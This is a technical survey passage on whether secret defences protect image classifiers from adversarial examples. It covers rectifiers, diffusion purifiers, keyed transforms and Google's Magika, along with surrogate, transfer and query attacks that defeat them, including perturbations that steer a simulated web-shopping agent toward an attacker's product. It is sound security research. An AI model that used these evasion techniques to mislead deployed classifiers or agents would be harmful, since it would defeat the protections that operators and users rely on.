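If the weights of a rectifying network leak, the operator can train another. This is feasible, since the original training took at least five passes over 200,000 images and the operator can reuse the universal perturbations computed for the first network. But retraining may not protect the operator as well as changing a cryptographic key, which makes everything the attacker knew about the old key worthless. A second rectifier trained on similar data with the same loss may share the weaknesses of the first, so the attacker's existing perturbations may still work.

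The weights meet the second condition less well. When the detector finds nothing, the system returns the classifier's scores for the original image. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can send an image to the system and compare the returned scores with the copy's scores for the same image. If they differ, the detector has flagged the image, and the returned scores are the classifier's response to the rectified version. The attacker could collect many such responses and train an imitation rectifier until its output, fed to the copied classifier, produces the same scores. This attack is inferred from the published decision rule, and Akhtar's team did not test it.

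An operator can respond by returning only labels and limiting the number of queries. Labels reveal less because the rectifier often leaves them unchanged, but a label that differs from the copy's still shows that the detector fired. These limits make imitation harder, but they don't meet the condition that queries reveal nothing.

### Training a stand-in

An attacker may not need to query the real system to design the attack. The training method is public, so the attacker can train a separate rectifier in front of the same classifier, craft an adversarial input against the two together, and send it to the real system. Whether this works depends on how similar independently trained rectifiers are.

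In the original tests with Euclidean perturbations, CaffeNet had a defence rate of 94.8% with the wrapper trained for VGG-F, close to the 96% with its own wrapper. Across both norms and all pairs of different networks, the rates ranged from about 74% to 95%. If rectifiers trained for different classifiers can replace each other, two trained for the same classifier should be even more alike. This is an inference that Akhtar and colleagues did not draw.

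The argument for secrecy has a gap, as the two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows. That classifier computes $3a + 4b$, and its rectifier sets $a$ to 0. A second rectifier could instead leave $a$ unchanged and set $b$ to 1.

| Image | Score after setting $a$ to 0 | Score after setting $b$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.2, 1) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Unaware attack (−0.46, 0.12) | 0.48 | 2.62 |
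| Adaptive attack on the first rectifier (0.2, −0.1) | −0.4 | 4.6 |

Both rectifiers defeat the unaware attack, but the attack built for the first does not work against the second, so two rectifiers can repair the same perturbations and still fail on different ones. Akhtar's explanation of the cross-network results also weakens the inference. He and his co-authors suspect that the wrappers generalise across networks because universal perturbations do, so the wrappers might share little beyond the patterns they remove.

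Evidence from other defences suggests that attacks computed on a stand-in model often work at least partly against the real one. Against the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues, an attack computed on an independently trained copy did about three-fifths as much damage as a direct attack. Networks with the same architecture, data and loss tend to learn similar functions, so if only the trained weights are secret, an attacker can likely train a similar network and use it to compute attacks.

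The claim that hiding the wrapper blocks joint optimisation therefore overstates what secrecy can do. The substitutes used against JPEG and Pixel Deflection showed that an attacker does not need exact gradients. An attacker without access to the wrapper can also guess what it does. In tests by Lin and colleagues, preparing perturbations for a range of possible compression strengths made them more damaging behind a JPEG filter that the attacker had never seen.

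### Attacks on the bare classifier, and the detector as a fallback

An attack that doesn't take the wrapper into account can still sometimes defeat it, as the perturbations by Mopuri and colleagues and the larger budgets in Borkar's tests showed. Secrecy cannot help against such attacks, because they don't depend on knowledge of the wrapper. Broader training might help, whether or not the rectifier is secret.

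The fallback argument in the footnote uses "stronger" in two senses. If a stronger perturbation is a larger one, it probably is easier to detect. When Akhtar and colleagues trained detectors on Euclidean-norm perturbations and tested them on maximum-norm ones, GoogLeNet's perturbations, which were shorter than those of the other two classifiers, escaped detection more often. A joint attack, however, is stronger because its perturbation points in a more effective direction. That perturbation can be no larger than the old attack's, and its greater effect need not make it easier to detect.

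Detection would not be enough either. The wrapper sends suspicious images through the rectifier, and a joint attack produces images that the rectifier fails to repair. The footnote's reasoning implies that Borkar's larger perturbations should have been easy to detect, yet they defeated the complete wrapper, including the detector. The fallback would work only if the system rejected suspicious images and the detector still worked against an attacker who had included it in the loss.

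### Secret keys in public designs

Some researchers accepted Kerckhoffs's principle and tried to give classifiers a secret key. Taran's team argued that every secure system needs some secret, so a defence against an attacker who knows everything will rarely be practical. They published their whole design except the key, a permutation that shuffles the pixels of every image before it reaches the classifier. The classifier is trained on images shuffled the same way. They proposed giving every installation its own key, so each self-driving car, for example, would have its own classifier.

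They tested the idea on two sets of small greyscale pictures. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 92–100% to 9–18%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 1% to at most 3%. On pictures of clothing, the clean error rate rose by up to four percentage points. The method did poorly on harder images. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) reports that the method correctly classified only 65.16% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet, because shuffling a whole picture destroys its shapes.

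AprilPyone and Kiya therefore divide each image into small square blocks and apply the same secret change within every block. They tried three versions:

- Pixel shuffling rearranges the values inside a block.
- Bit flipping inverts half of the values, so that a brightness of 40 becomes 215.
- The encryption version replaces half of the values with the output of a cipher.

With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the encryption version was 92.30% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.45% for an undefended network. Its accuracy was 91.48% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. The attackers knew the algorithm and the classifier's weights, but computed their perturbations with a key of their own.

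A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, so the number of possible keys is

$$48! \approx 1.2 \times 10^{61} \quad\text{for shuffling}, \qquad \binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13} \quad\text{for bit flipping}.$$

Nobody can try all of these keys on a neural network, at least for shuffling. Bit flipping with 2 by 2 blocks has only 924 keys, which would take minutes to try. But an attacker who has the weights can improve a guess step by step. AprilPyone and Kiya tested this attack themselves. They started from a random key, swapped two of its entries, and kept the swap if the classifier became more accurate on a batch of images. After ten rounds, or about 11,000 trial swaps, the attack succeeded on 77.76% of images against bit flipping, but on less than 4% against shuffling and encryption.

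The encryption version selects its values in the same way as bit flipping and has the same number of possible selections, yet it held up far better. Resistance depends on whether a partly correct key already helps the attacker, which is hard to judge from the number of keys. The search was also fairly weak because it used only average accuracy, whereas an attacker with the weights could use gradients. Shuffling a block is a linear operation, so the attacker could try to learn a 48 by 48 matrix in its place from labelled images.

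A more basic problem is that AprilPyone and Kiya assume the attacker never sees the classifier's output under the correct key. That may be reasonable if every user must supply a key, but in their other scenario the provider stores the key and applies it to each incoming image, as in a car. Anyone who shows the car an image then gets an answer under the correct key. Because AprilPyone and Kiya ran their query attacks with the attacker's own key, they did not test this case and only assume that queries reveal nothing.

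Taran and colleagues let the attacker see the classifier's answers, but they left gradient-free attacks to later work. They also acknowledge that an attacker who could see the shuffled image would easily discover the key, or could train a network to imitate the shuffling.

A secret key may not protect a classifier the way it protects a message, even if nobody can extract it. Reading an encrypted message requires the key or a flaw in the cipher, but an attacker on a classifier only needs an image that gets the wrong label. The keyed system still has adversarial perturbations, and each answer to a query reveals some information about where they are, so an attacker can search for them by trial and error without learning the key.

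### A stand-in with the wrong key

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) provide the clearest evidence on stand-ins for keyed systems in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*. They wanted to give every device its own key, so that breaking one device would not endanger the others. Training a classifier from scratch for each key would take too much computation, so they adapted a public classifier with block-wise shuffling. They either retrained all its weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones (1.38 million, compared with 86.57 million for full retraining).

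In one test they attacked the public classifier directly. In another they guessed a key, trained a stand-in model with it, and attacked the stand-in. The table gives the target's accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Training | Block size | Clean images | Attack on the public classifier | Attack on a stand-in with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
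| All weights | 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
| All weights | 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

The attack using the stand-in reduced the accuracy of the defence in the last row to almost nothing, even though the stand-in had the wrong key. The attack on the public classifier lowered it by less than one point, so testing only that attack would make the defence look excellent. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels contain 768 values and so allow far more keys than smaller blocks, but the attacker did not need to find the right one.

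MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA did not let the first layer adapt fully to the shuffling. The frozen weights shared by the target and the stand-in may also explain the result, since they make the two models similar. The fully retrained classifiers resisted the same attack, which is the best result for a keyed defence described here so far. However, the designers ran this test themselves, and their attacker did not query the target and apparently did not combine several stand-ins with different keys.

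The experiment also shows how much computing time a new key takes. Full retraining took about 900 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or 60 hours of processor time, while LoRA took about 20. LoRA was faster, but its secret failed. Both methods also require changing the classifier whenever the key changes, which gives up the main advantage of a wrapper.

### Hiding the design in hardware

Rakin, He and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Pre-Processing*, instead tried to make the design itself unreadable. Their layer compresses the brightness values with a smooth curve, filters and normalises them, rounds them to 15 levels and encodes each level as a string of bits. Earlier work had shown that attackers can approximate the gradients of such steps, and they concluded from it that no defence of this kind survives an attacker with full access. They therefore proposed putting the layer in circuits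 whose layout looks the same whatever function they compute, and which respond only to someone with the key.

On the digit images, the system was 98.29% accurate under a seven-step attack without any training on attacked images, where an earlier defence had scored 0%. But the attacker in this test could not use or approximate gradients through the layer, and Rakin and colleagues suggest that future attacks should have to succeed under the same restriction. The result therefore measures accuracy only when the most effective attack is excluded.

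Their assumptions also conflict. The attacker may have the training data both before and after processing. This provides matched inputs and outputs of the hidden layer, the access that Taran and colleagues regard as fatal. The attacker could fit a smooth function to these pairs and backpropagate through it. Imitating the circuit this way requires no key, so a large number of possible keys, which the authors estimate at $9 \times 10^{77}$ for a simple case, does not prevent it. The paper also lists the layer's steps, so the design became public when the paper appeared.

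### Attackers with little access

Many real attackers are less capable than much of this criticism assumes. A spammer or a seller in an online shop may have no machine-learning expertise, no copy of the model and little reason to acquire either. Carlini and colleagues accept that motives and access matter. They note that few people stand to earn money by confusing self-driving cars, whereas malware writers and advertisers have obvious reasons to evade the classifiers that block them. They think a test for a spam filter should look very different from a worst-case test for a car if spammers have no access to the filter's model. They also say that attack papers should stay within the limits that a defence states.

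A defender may reasonably assume that the attacker lacks the weights, provided that the claim of robustness states this assumption. Carlini's group rejects the further assumption that the attacker will never consider that a defence exists. Considering that possibility takes no effort, whereas stealing weights does.

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence explicitly designed to stop weak attackers. It trains a classifier so that certain internal responses stay within set limits on ordinary images, and raises an alarm when an input breaks a limit. The choice of responses and limits serves as a secret key. A manufacturer could use one key for cheap consumer products and another for expensive industrial ones, so that an attack developed on the consumer version might fail on the industrial one. Checking the limits takes almost no computation, so the defence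 suits small battery-powered devices.

On a network for handwritten digits, the trap flagged 99% of images from a one-step attack with a very large budget, but only 14% of those from DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool used no information about the trap, so keeping the key more secret would not have helped. The designers concede that attacks with many steps can break the trap and say they wanted to stop attacks that take little computation and are run at scale. The choice of key also matters. Three different rules caught 94%, 92% and 61% of images from the same projected gradient descent attack, so an operator who changes the key after a leak may end up with a weaker defence.

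The argument that secrecy protects against unskilled attackers is least convincing for universal perturbations, which the rectifying network was built to stop. One skilled person can compute such a perturbation and publish it, and everyone else only has to add it to their images. The same is true of a perturbation built against a stand-in for the wrapper. The defender therefore has to worry about the most capable attacker willing to share, even if few of the people who use the attack could have computed it themselves.

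### Secrecy as one layer

Hall and colleagues grant that an operator who has taken every known precaution may well make an attacker's work harder by also keeping the system's details secret, since the attacker first has to find out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives a false sense of security and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the flaws.

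By this standard the rectifying network uses secrecy in the wrong place. Secrecy is the main defence proposed against joint attacks, with an untested detector as backup, when it should be an extra obstacle in front of a wrapper that already withstands them. The network's history also shows the value of outside scrutiny. Mopuri and colleagues could measure its weakness against new perturbations because its designers had shared their code. Without such scrutiny, an operator with a private wrapper of the same kind might still believe that its defence rate was 97%.

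Openness does not guarantee scrutiny, though. Hall's group cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that publishing code helps only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws they report. The argument for openness also draws on decades of experience with ciphers and software, where public testing has produced some reliable designs. Testing of wrappers has mostly exposed weaknesses, and no replacement has emerged that withstands full-strength adaptive attacks. An operator who must use a weak wrapper today may therefore gain some time by hiding its weights and configuration.

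An operator can test a wrapper openly before keeping it secret. According to Hall and his co-authors, NIST requires candidate cryptographic standards to be published in full and to survive public attempts to break them, and companies may then use the winners in closed systems. The operator of a wrapper could similarly choose a published design, attack it with full knowledge of the weights, and then keep its own copy private. The operator could use the accuracy under that attack to estimate the accuracy likely to remain if the secret gets out.

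## How much protection secrecy has given in tests

Researchers can estimate what a secret is worth by attacking the same wrapper twice, once without any knowledge of it and once with full knowledge:

$$V = A_{\text{unaware}} - A_{\text{adaptive}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy that remains under each attack. If a wrapped system is 80% accurate under the first attack and 30% under the second, secrecy is worth about 50 percentage points. Both accuracies are upper bounds, so a better attack of either kind would change the estimate. The operator also gets the full benefit only while attackers know nothing about the wrapper. An attacker who guesses part of the secret, or learns it from the system's answers, will usually do better than the unaware one.

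### A shopping agent behind a purifier

Lin and colleagues recently measured this gap in a simulated web shop. Each page is a 960 by 540 pixel image with five product cards and a search box that names a product. Each card shows a 176 by 176 pixel photo above a product number, a price and a rating, and the agent answers with one of the five numbers. The attacker can alter the photo on one wrong card, with a budget of 64/255, to try to make the agent pick that card.

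The team attacked 60 pages. For each page, the unaware attacker computed eight perturbations on the agent's model without any wrapper, and the team counted the most damaging one. With no defence, at least one of the eight made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages.

The adaptive attacker started from one of these perturbations and improved it with 60 rounds of projected gradient descent through the wrapper and the model together. JPEG required a substitute gradient (BPDA) for this step. For wrappers that use randomness, the attacker averaged over two noise draws per round. The attacker computed two perturbations, one that could vary freely from pixel to pixel and one that was smooth and low-frequency. Again, only the most damaging result counted, whether it came from the adaptive attack or the unaware one.

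Besides JPEG and added noise, the wrappers included several diffusion purifiers. One uses a fixed noise level, Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise where the agent's model has the highest attention, SSNI estimates a noise level for each input, and DiffCAP increases the noise until it meets a stopping rule. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets, and the last column is the difference between the two accuracies. SSNI and DiffCAP were tested against the attacks on only 20 pages.

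| Wrapper | Clean cost | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 (28.3–51.7) | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) | 31.7 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 (28.3–51.3) | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) | 27.5 |
| Fixed-level diffusion | 4.0 | 85.0 (75.0–93.3) | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) | 34.2 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5 (79.2–94.2) | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) | 30.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger noise | 5.3 | 89.2 (81.7–95.8) | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) | 8.4 |
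| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 (25.0–65.0) | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) | 15.0 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 (10.0–45.0) | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) | 15.0 |

Secrecy added about 30 points of accuracy for both JPEG and Divide-and-Conquer. Against the adaptive attacker, JPEG kept less than the 20% accuracy the agent would get by choosing at random, while Divide-and-Conquer still kept more than half.

The version with stronger noise lost much less accuracy when the attacker knew about it. It raises the noise outside the regions that get the most attention from 0.20 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is the most noise the diffusion model can handle. This lowers clean accuracy by another 2.3 points but raises accuracy against the adaptive attacker by 23.3 points. An operator who accepts the lower clean accuracy therefore gets most of the protection that secrecy would have provided.

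That conclusion depends on the 80.8%, which is an upper bound and the least tested of the main results. To check whether 60 rounds were enough, Lin's team extended the attack to 180 rounds on 20 pages and restarted it once. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points with the ordinary Divide-and-Conquer and by 15 points with the fixed noise level. They did not run this check on the stronger-noise version. The check is also hard to interpret, because Divide-and-Conquer was already 97.5% accurate on those 20 pages before the extension, compared with 57.5% on all 60 in the main test. Either the pages were unusually easy or the check used a weaker form of the attack.

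The sample is also small. With 60 pages, each page changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and most of the intervals are more than 15 points wide. Lin and his co-authors confirmed the Divide-and-Conquer result for unaware attackers on 273 more attacked pages, where accuracy was 83.2%, but they ran the adaptive attack only on the original set. The gap for JPEG is large enough to hold despite these doubts, because its two intervals are far apart.

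### What the clean cost allows

An operator who does not want to depend on secrecy can try a stronger wrapper, but the loss of accuracy on clean inputs limits how strong it can be. In the web shop, doubling the fixed noise level from 0.2 to 0.4 increased that loss from 4.0 to 15.5 points. Accuracy under the unaware attack did not improve and may have fallen slightly, from 85.0% to 81.7%.

Stronger JPEG compression is not a good alternative either. At quality 10, the strongest setting tested, accuracy was 68.3% against the unaware attacker, and accuracy on clean pages fell by 7.5 points. The stronger-noise purifier did better, even against an attacker who knew about it, and reduced clean accuracy less.

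The team found that purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. The agent decides almost entirely by the photo of the requested product. When the researchers blanked out that photo, the agent's accuracy dropped to 21.0%, about chance. The agent therefore relies on the same few pixels that the attacker targets and the purifier changes, so the operator cannot protect them without also risking damage to them.

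The loss of accuracy on clean inputs also depends on how the operator combines several runs of a random purifier. On photographs containing text, Divide-and-Conquer lost 10.8 points when the team averaged the scores of four runs, but only 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20. At 1.41 seconds per run, 20 runs in sequence take about 28 seconds per photograph.

### Attacks computed on a guess

An attacker who doesn't know the wrapper can guess what it does and attack the guess. The two-pixel classifier shows how accurate the guess has to be. It computes $3a + 4b$, and the hidden rectifier sets $a$ to 0. Suppose the attacker wrongly guesses that the rectifier multiplies $a$ by 0.3. The guessed system's score is then $0.9a + 4b$, and its gradient is $(0.9, 4)$, which has length 4.1. With the same budget of 1.1 as before, the attacker moves the image by

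$$-1.1 \times \frac{(0.9,\ 4)}{4.1} \approx (-0.24,\ -1.07),$$

which takes it from $(0.2, 1)$ to about $(-0.04, -0.07)$. The guessed system gives this image a score of −0.33. The real system, which ignores $a$, gives it a score of about −0.29, so the attack succeeds there too. With perfect knowledge the attacker would have reached −0.4.

If the attacker guesses that the rectifier multiplies $a$ by some other number $k$, the real score after the attack is

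$$4\left(1 - \frac{4.4}{\sqrt{9k^2 + 16}}\right).$$

This is negative for every $k$ from 0 to about 0.61. The unaware attacker in effect assumes that $k = 1$ and fails, but any guess that the rectifier at least roughly halves $a$ is accurate enough for the attack to succeed. A larger budget allows a less accurate guess. At a budget of 1.0, an attacker who guesses perfectly only just reaches the decision boundary, while above 1.25 the attacker doesn't need to guess.

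An attack still fails if the attacker guesses the wrong kind of wrapper, for example by preparing for the earlier rectifier that overwrites $b$ instead of $a$. The protection from secrecy therefore depends on how similar the wrappers that operators might plausibly use are to each other.

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, passes images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The operator trains several autoencoders and picks among them at random, so the attacker does not know which one is in use. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet later that year by training their own autoencoders and computing perturbations that worked against those. The same perturbations also worked against MagNet's hidden autoencoders.

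Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with recent purifiers. Their attacker could not query the target and had only one surrogate, built from the target's classifier and a purifier that might be quite different from the target's. The best surrogate purifier was a small diffusion model that cleans an image in three denoising steps. The attacker ran 40 rounds of projected gradient descent through it with a perturbation limit of 4/255, averaging over five noise draws per round, then sent the resulting image to eight other purifiers.

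The table gives the percentage of 500 attacked images that each system labelled wrongly. The columns differ only in what the attacker put in front of the classifier when computing the attack. The first row is a partial exception because the averaging filter is both target and surrogate there.

| Hidden purifier | No purifier | Averaging filter | Small diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
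| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |

The paper reports an average transfer success of 80.4% for the diffusion surrogate, but that average counts the classifier without a purifier as a ninth target. For the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for attacks computed without any purifier. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on at least 97% of images against every purifier.

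DiffPure mislabelled hardly more images from attacks computed without a purifier than clean images, and computing the attack through the averaging filter barely changed this. A defender who tested only these two attacks would have concluded that DiffPure was safe against attackers who did not know about it.

The results are lopsided because the diffusion surrogate removes much of what a filter removes, and more. A perturbation that survives diffusion therefore tends to survive a filter too, while an attack computed through a filter can rely on patterns that diffusion destroys. An attacker who doesn't know which purifier is in use should compute the attack through a strong one, which took Wang's team about 2.3 minutes per image.

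The attacker's surrogate used the same nominal noise level as four of the five diffusion purifiers, but a different denoising procedure. This similarity can't fully explain the result, because MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise, and JPEG, which doesn't use diffusion, were also vulnerable.

All eight systems also used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had a copy. This is a fair test of a secret wrapper around a public classifier, the arrangement Akhtar and colleagues had in mind. An operator who also hides the classifier may be better protected. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with no purifier and sent the images to three other ordinary classifiers, projected gradient descent succeeded on only 2.8% of images on average. The best of six attacks designed for transfer reached 14.3%. That attack reached 71.9% with a budget of 16/255, so a hidden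 classifier protects mainly against small perturbations. They did not test a hidden classifier and a hidden purifier together.

MagNet is based on the idea of switching randomly between purifiers. Switching helps if an image that defeats one purifier usually fails against another. In these tests, images made with a single surrogate defeated each of the eight purifiers more than half the time, so switching among them would add little protection.

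Attackers can also prepare for a range of possible designs. Face recognition systems usually locate and crop the face before identifying it, and an attacker may not know which face detector a system uses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) added transformations that imitate this preprocessing to several existing attacks. The attacks then worked better against systems whose face detector differed from the one the attacker had assumed. When the attacker had guessed correctly, the transformations weakened the attacks slightly, but not enough to lower their success rate.

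### Learning the secret from answers

A transfer attack may fail because the attacker's guess about the system is bad, but an attacker who can query the system doesn't need to guess. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed how to attack a system that returns only a label. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image perturbed so heavily that the system mislabels it, then reduces the perturbation in small steps, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong. The result is an image close to the original that the system still mislabels.

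A hidden wrapper slows query attacks. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that one preprocessing step in front of a classifier made the best query attacks up to seven times less effective. They studied steps that many image services use, such as cropping, resizing, quantisation and JPEG compression. These steps remove certain changes to the input, and an attacker who does not know this wastes queries on those changes.

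If a service shrinks an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, fewer than 5% of the original pixels reach the classifier. An attacker who doesn't know about the shrinking may change them all, in which case most of the perturbation is discarded. One who does know can search only among the pixels the service keeps. Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that take preprocessing into account in this way, and these outperformed attacks that didn't.

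They also developed a method to identify the preprocessing steps a service uses. The two-pixel system shows why labels can be enough to do this. The image $(-0.1, 0.01)$ lies close to the decision boundary. If the rectifier sets $a$ to 0, the score is 0.04 and the label is positive. If it multiplies $a$ by 0.3, the score is −0.05 and the label is negative. So the attacker can tell from one query which of these two rectifiers is in use.

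Using queries to identify a hidden preprocessing step works well when the attacker can list the plausible candidates. There are a limited number of common ways to resize or compress a picture, so keeping a standard filter secret gives very little protection. A trained rectifier has hundreds of thousands of weights, and the attacker can't try every combination of values. Sitawarin and colleagues did not show that queries can recover such a network, although an attacker may not need its exact weights.

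AI-Guardian, a defence presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, uses a secret mask to resist adversarial inputs. Carlini (2023) broke it within months in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* and concluded that it was no more robust than a system with no defence. According to IT World Canada, a trade publication, the attack identified the mask and used it to craft images that got past the defence, which lowered robustness from 98% to 8%. Secrecy therefore accounted for about 90 of the 98 points.

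Carlini wrote none of the attack code himself. He instructed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, to implement each step. This shows that writing an adaptive attack had become less work for an expert, but not that someone without expertise could have done the same, because Carlini still had to supply the ideas and guide the model.

### Hidden preprocessing in Gmail

Most of these tests used simulated systems or research benchmarks. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, examined Magika, a classifier that Google uses to protect Gmail. Magika identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to a suitable malware scanner. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF may go to a scanner not designed to recognise the threat.

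Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published its weights and used the same ones in Gmail, so the attackers had full access. They looked for bytes they could change without damaging the file, such as those inside comments. They used the gradient to find which of these mattered most, tried new values, and kept the change that misled the classifier most. After changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika on 90% of files in seven common formats.

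With Google's permission, the researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They had to remove the file's extension and evade an older type detector because Gmail did not rely on Magika alone.

They then worked with Google's engineers to test how much protection Gmail would gain by using a private version of the classifier. The attacker would still know the general design and could train substitutes on similar data. When the operator hid only the weights, by retraining from a different random start, an attack computed on one substitute succeeded on 35% of files with ten bytes changed, compared with 90% for a direct attack. But when the attackers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, their success rate approached that of the direct attack.

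Hiding the preprocessing worked better at first. In this test the private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes from the published ones, and it could take different numbers of bytes from each part of the file. An attack computed on a single substitute transferred much less often than before, because the private model might not read some of the altered bytes and would receive others at different positions in its input.

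The attackers responded by training substitutes with up to 4,096 different positions. With enough of these, their success rate rose above 90%. They could reduce the work by sending the target test files whose contents they had shifted by various amounts and using the changes in its labels to narrow down the likely positions. They then trained new substitutes for those positions only. The secret made the attack take considerably more work but did not stop an attacker with enough computing power.

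Nasr and his co-authors also tried publishing a misleading model. They fine-tuned the public version so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private one's, while its accuracy stayed nearly the same. Attacks built on the public model then transferred less well to the private one. But the attackers knew the method, so they could fine-tune more versions in the same way and attack those together, which again made the attack much more effective.

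The defence Google finally adopted combines a public design with a secret key. It splits the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses ten or more. The classifier learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. More rounds would hide the input better, but they made the classifier much less accurate, because a full cipher leaves no pattern for it to learn. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

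To test the defence, the team trained 512 substitutes with different keys and computed changes that fooled all of them. Even when it changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded on only about 20% of files. This is stronger evidence for a keyed defence than the earlier image experiments provide, because the attack combined many substitutes and the system went into real use.

The limit on changed bytes is artificial, however, because nobody looks at the raw contents of an attachment, and most common formats leave room for more than 1,000 altered bytes near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes could mislead the keyed classifier even when they chose the new values at random. They acknowledge that an attacker with access to the private model, or with enough queries, could still defeat it. They tested transfer from substitute models, so they didn't measure how many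 queries a query-based attack would need.

The approach may not suit other tasks. The team suspects it works because file types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after scrambling. Images are harder to classify, as the earlier tests with shuffled pixels showed. The operator also has to retrain Magika for each new key, as with the keyed image classifiers.

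## Whether the sequence of attacks and defences can end

The researchers who attacked Magika answered each change to its private version, until the scrambled version held up better than the rest. A better attack could restart the exchange. The exchange ends for good only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its choice after learning the other's. Whether the two sides reach one depends on who has to commit first and who can randomise.

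### Who moves last

The defender chooses a wrapper $R$ and the attacker chooses an attack $a$, which perturbs each image within the budget. Let $e(R, a)$ be the resulting error rate, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. Whoever chooses second can respond to the other's choice, so

$$\max_a \min_R e(R,a) \;\leq\; \min_R \max_a e(R,a).$$

On the left the attacker commits first, and on the right the defender does. Suppose there are two wrappers and two attacks, with these success rates for the attacker:

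| | Attack built for A | Attack built for B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper A | 90% | 20% |
| Wrapper B | 20% | 90% |

Attacks succeed 90% of the time if the defender commits to either wrapper first, but only 20% of the time if the attacker commits first. Either side therefore gains 70 percentage points by moving last.

In tests of the rectifying network, the defence and the attack each did well when they came last. The network's designers trained it against perturbations they had already computed, whereas Borkar's team attacked the finished rectifier.

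Publishing a wrapper commits the defender, because the paper and the code stay the same while attackers study them. Deploying one commits the operator for as long as it stays in service, because the operator has to process each image with whichever wrapper is running when it arrives. Attackers sometimes commit too, since someone who paints a perturbation on a road sign or publishes a universal perturbation cannot adjust it after the defender responds.

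An operator who notices an attack can respond by retraining the wrapper. But a successful perturbation produces an ordinary-looking wrong label, so the operator may never notice the attack. Retraining can also be slow. MaungMaung's keyed classifiers took hours to retrain, whereas Wang's team computed a transfer attack on an image in minutes.

Regularly replacing a wrapper limits how long an attack stays useful, but only if attacks on the old wrapper fail against the new one. If breaking a wrapper takes a day and the operator replaces it every week, the system is exposed for six days out of seven. If the operator replaces it twice a day, each wrapper is replaced before the attacker can break it.

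Tracking queries could stop attacks that learn from the system's answers. The Boundary Attack, for example, sends many slightly altered copies of one picture, and an operator can detect and block such a series. The attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts. A transfer attack avoids this tracking because the attacker may send only one image.

### Hiding the draw instead of the design

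The operator can also keep both wrappers and pick one at random for each image. If the operator picks A with probability $p$, the attack built for A succeeds at a rate of $0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$, and the attack built for B succeeds at a rate of $0.9 - 0.7p$. The higher of these two rates is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where both are 55%. Picking each wrapper half the time, without revealing the choice, therefore lowers the attacker's best success rate from 90% to 55%.

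An attacker who picks between the two attacks by flipping a coin also gets 55%, whichever wrapper the operator uses. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. The defence meets Kerckhoffs's principle because the operator can publish both wrappers and the probabilities, and needs to hide only the outcome of each draw.

If a third attack succeeds 80% of the time against either wrapper, a fair random choice between the wrappers lowers the attacker's best success rate only from 90% to 80%. An attacker who knows which wrapper is running would use the attack built for it, which succeeds 90% of the time. When the wrapper is chosen at random, the third attack still succeeds 80% of the time, whatever the probability of each wrapper.

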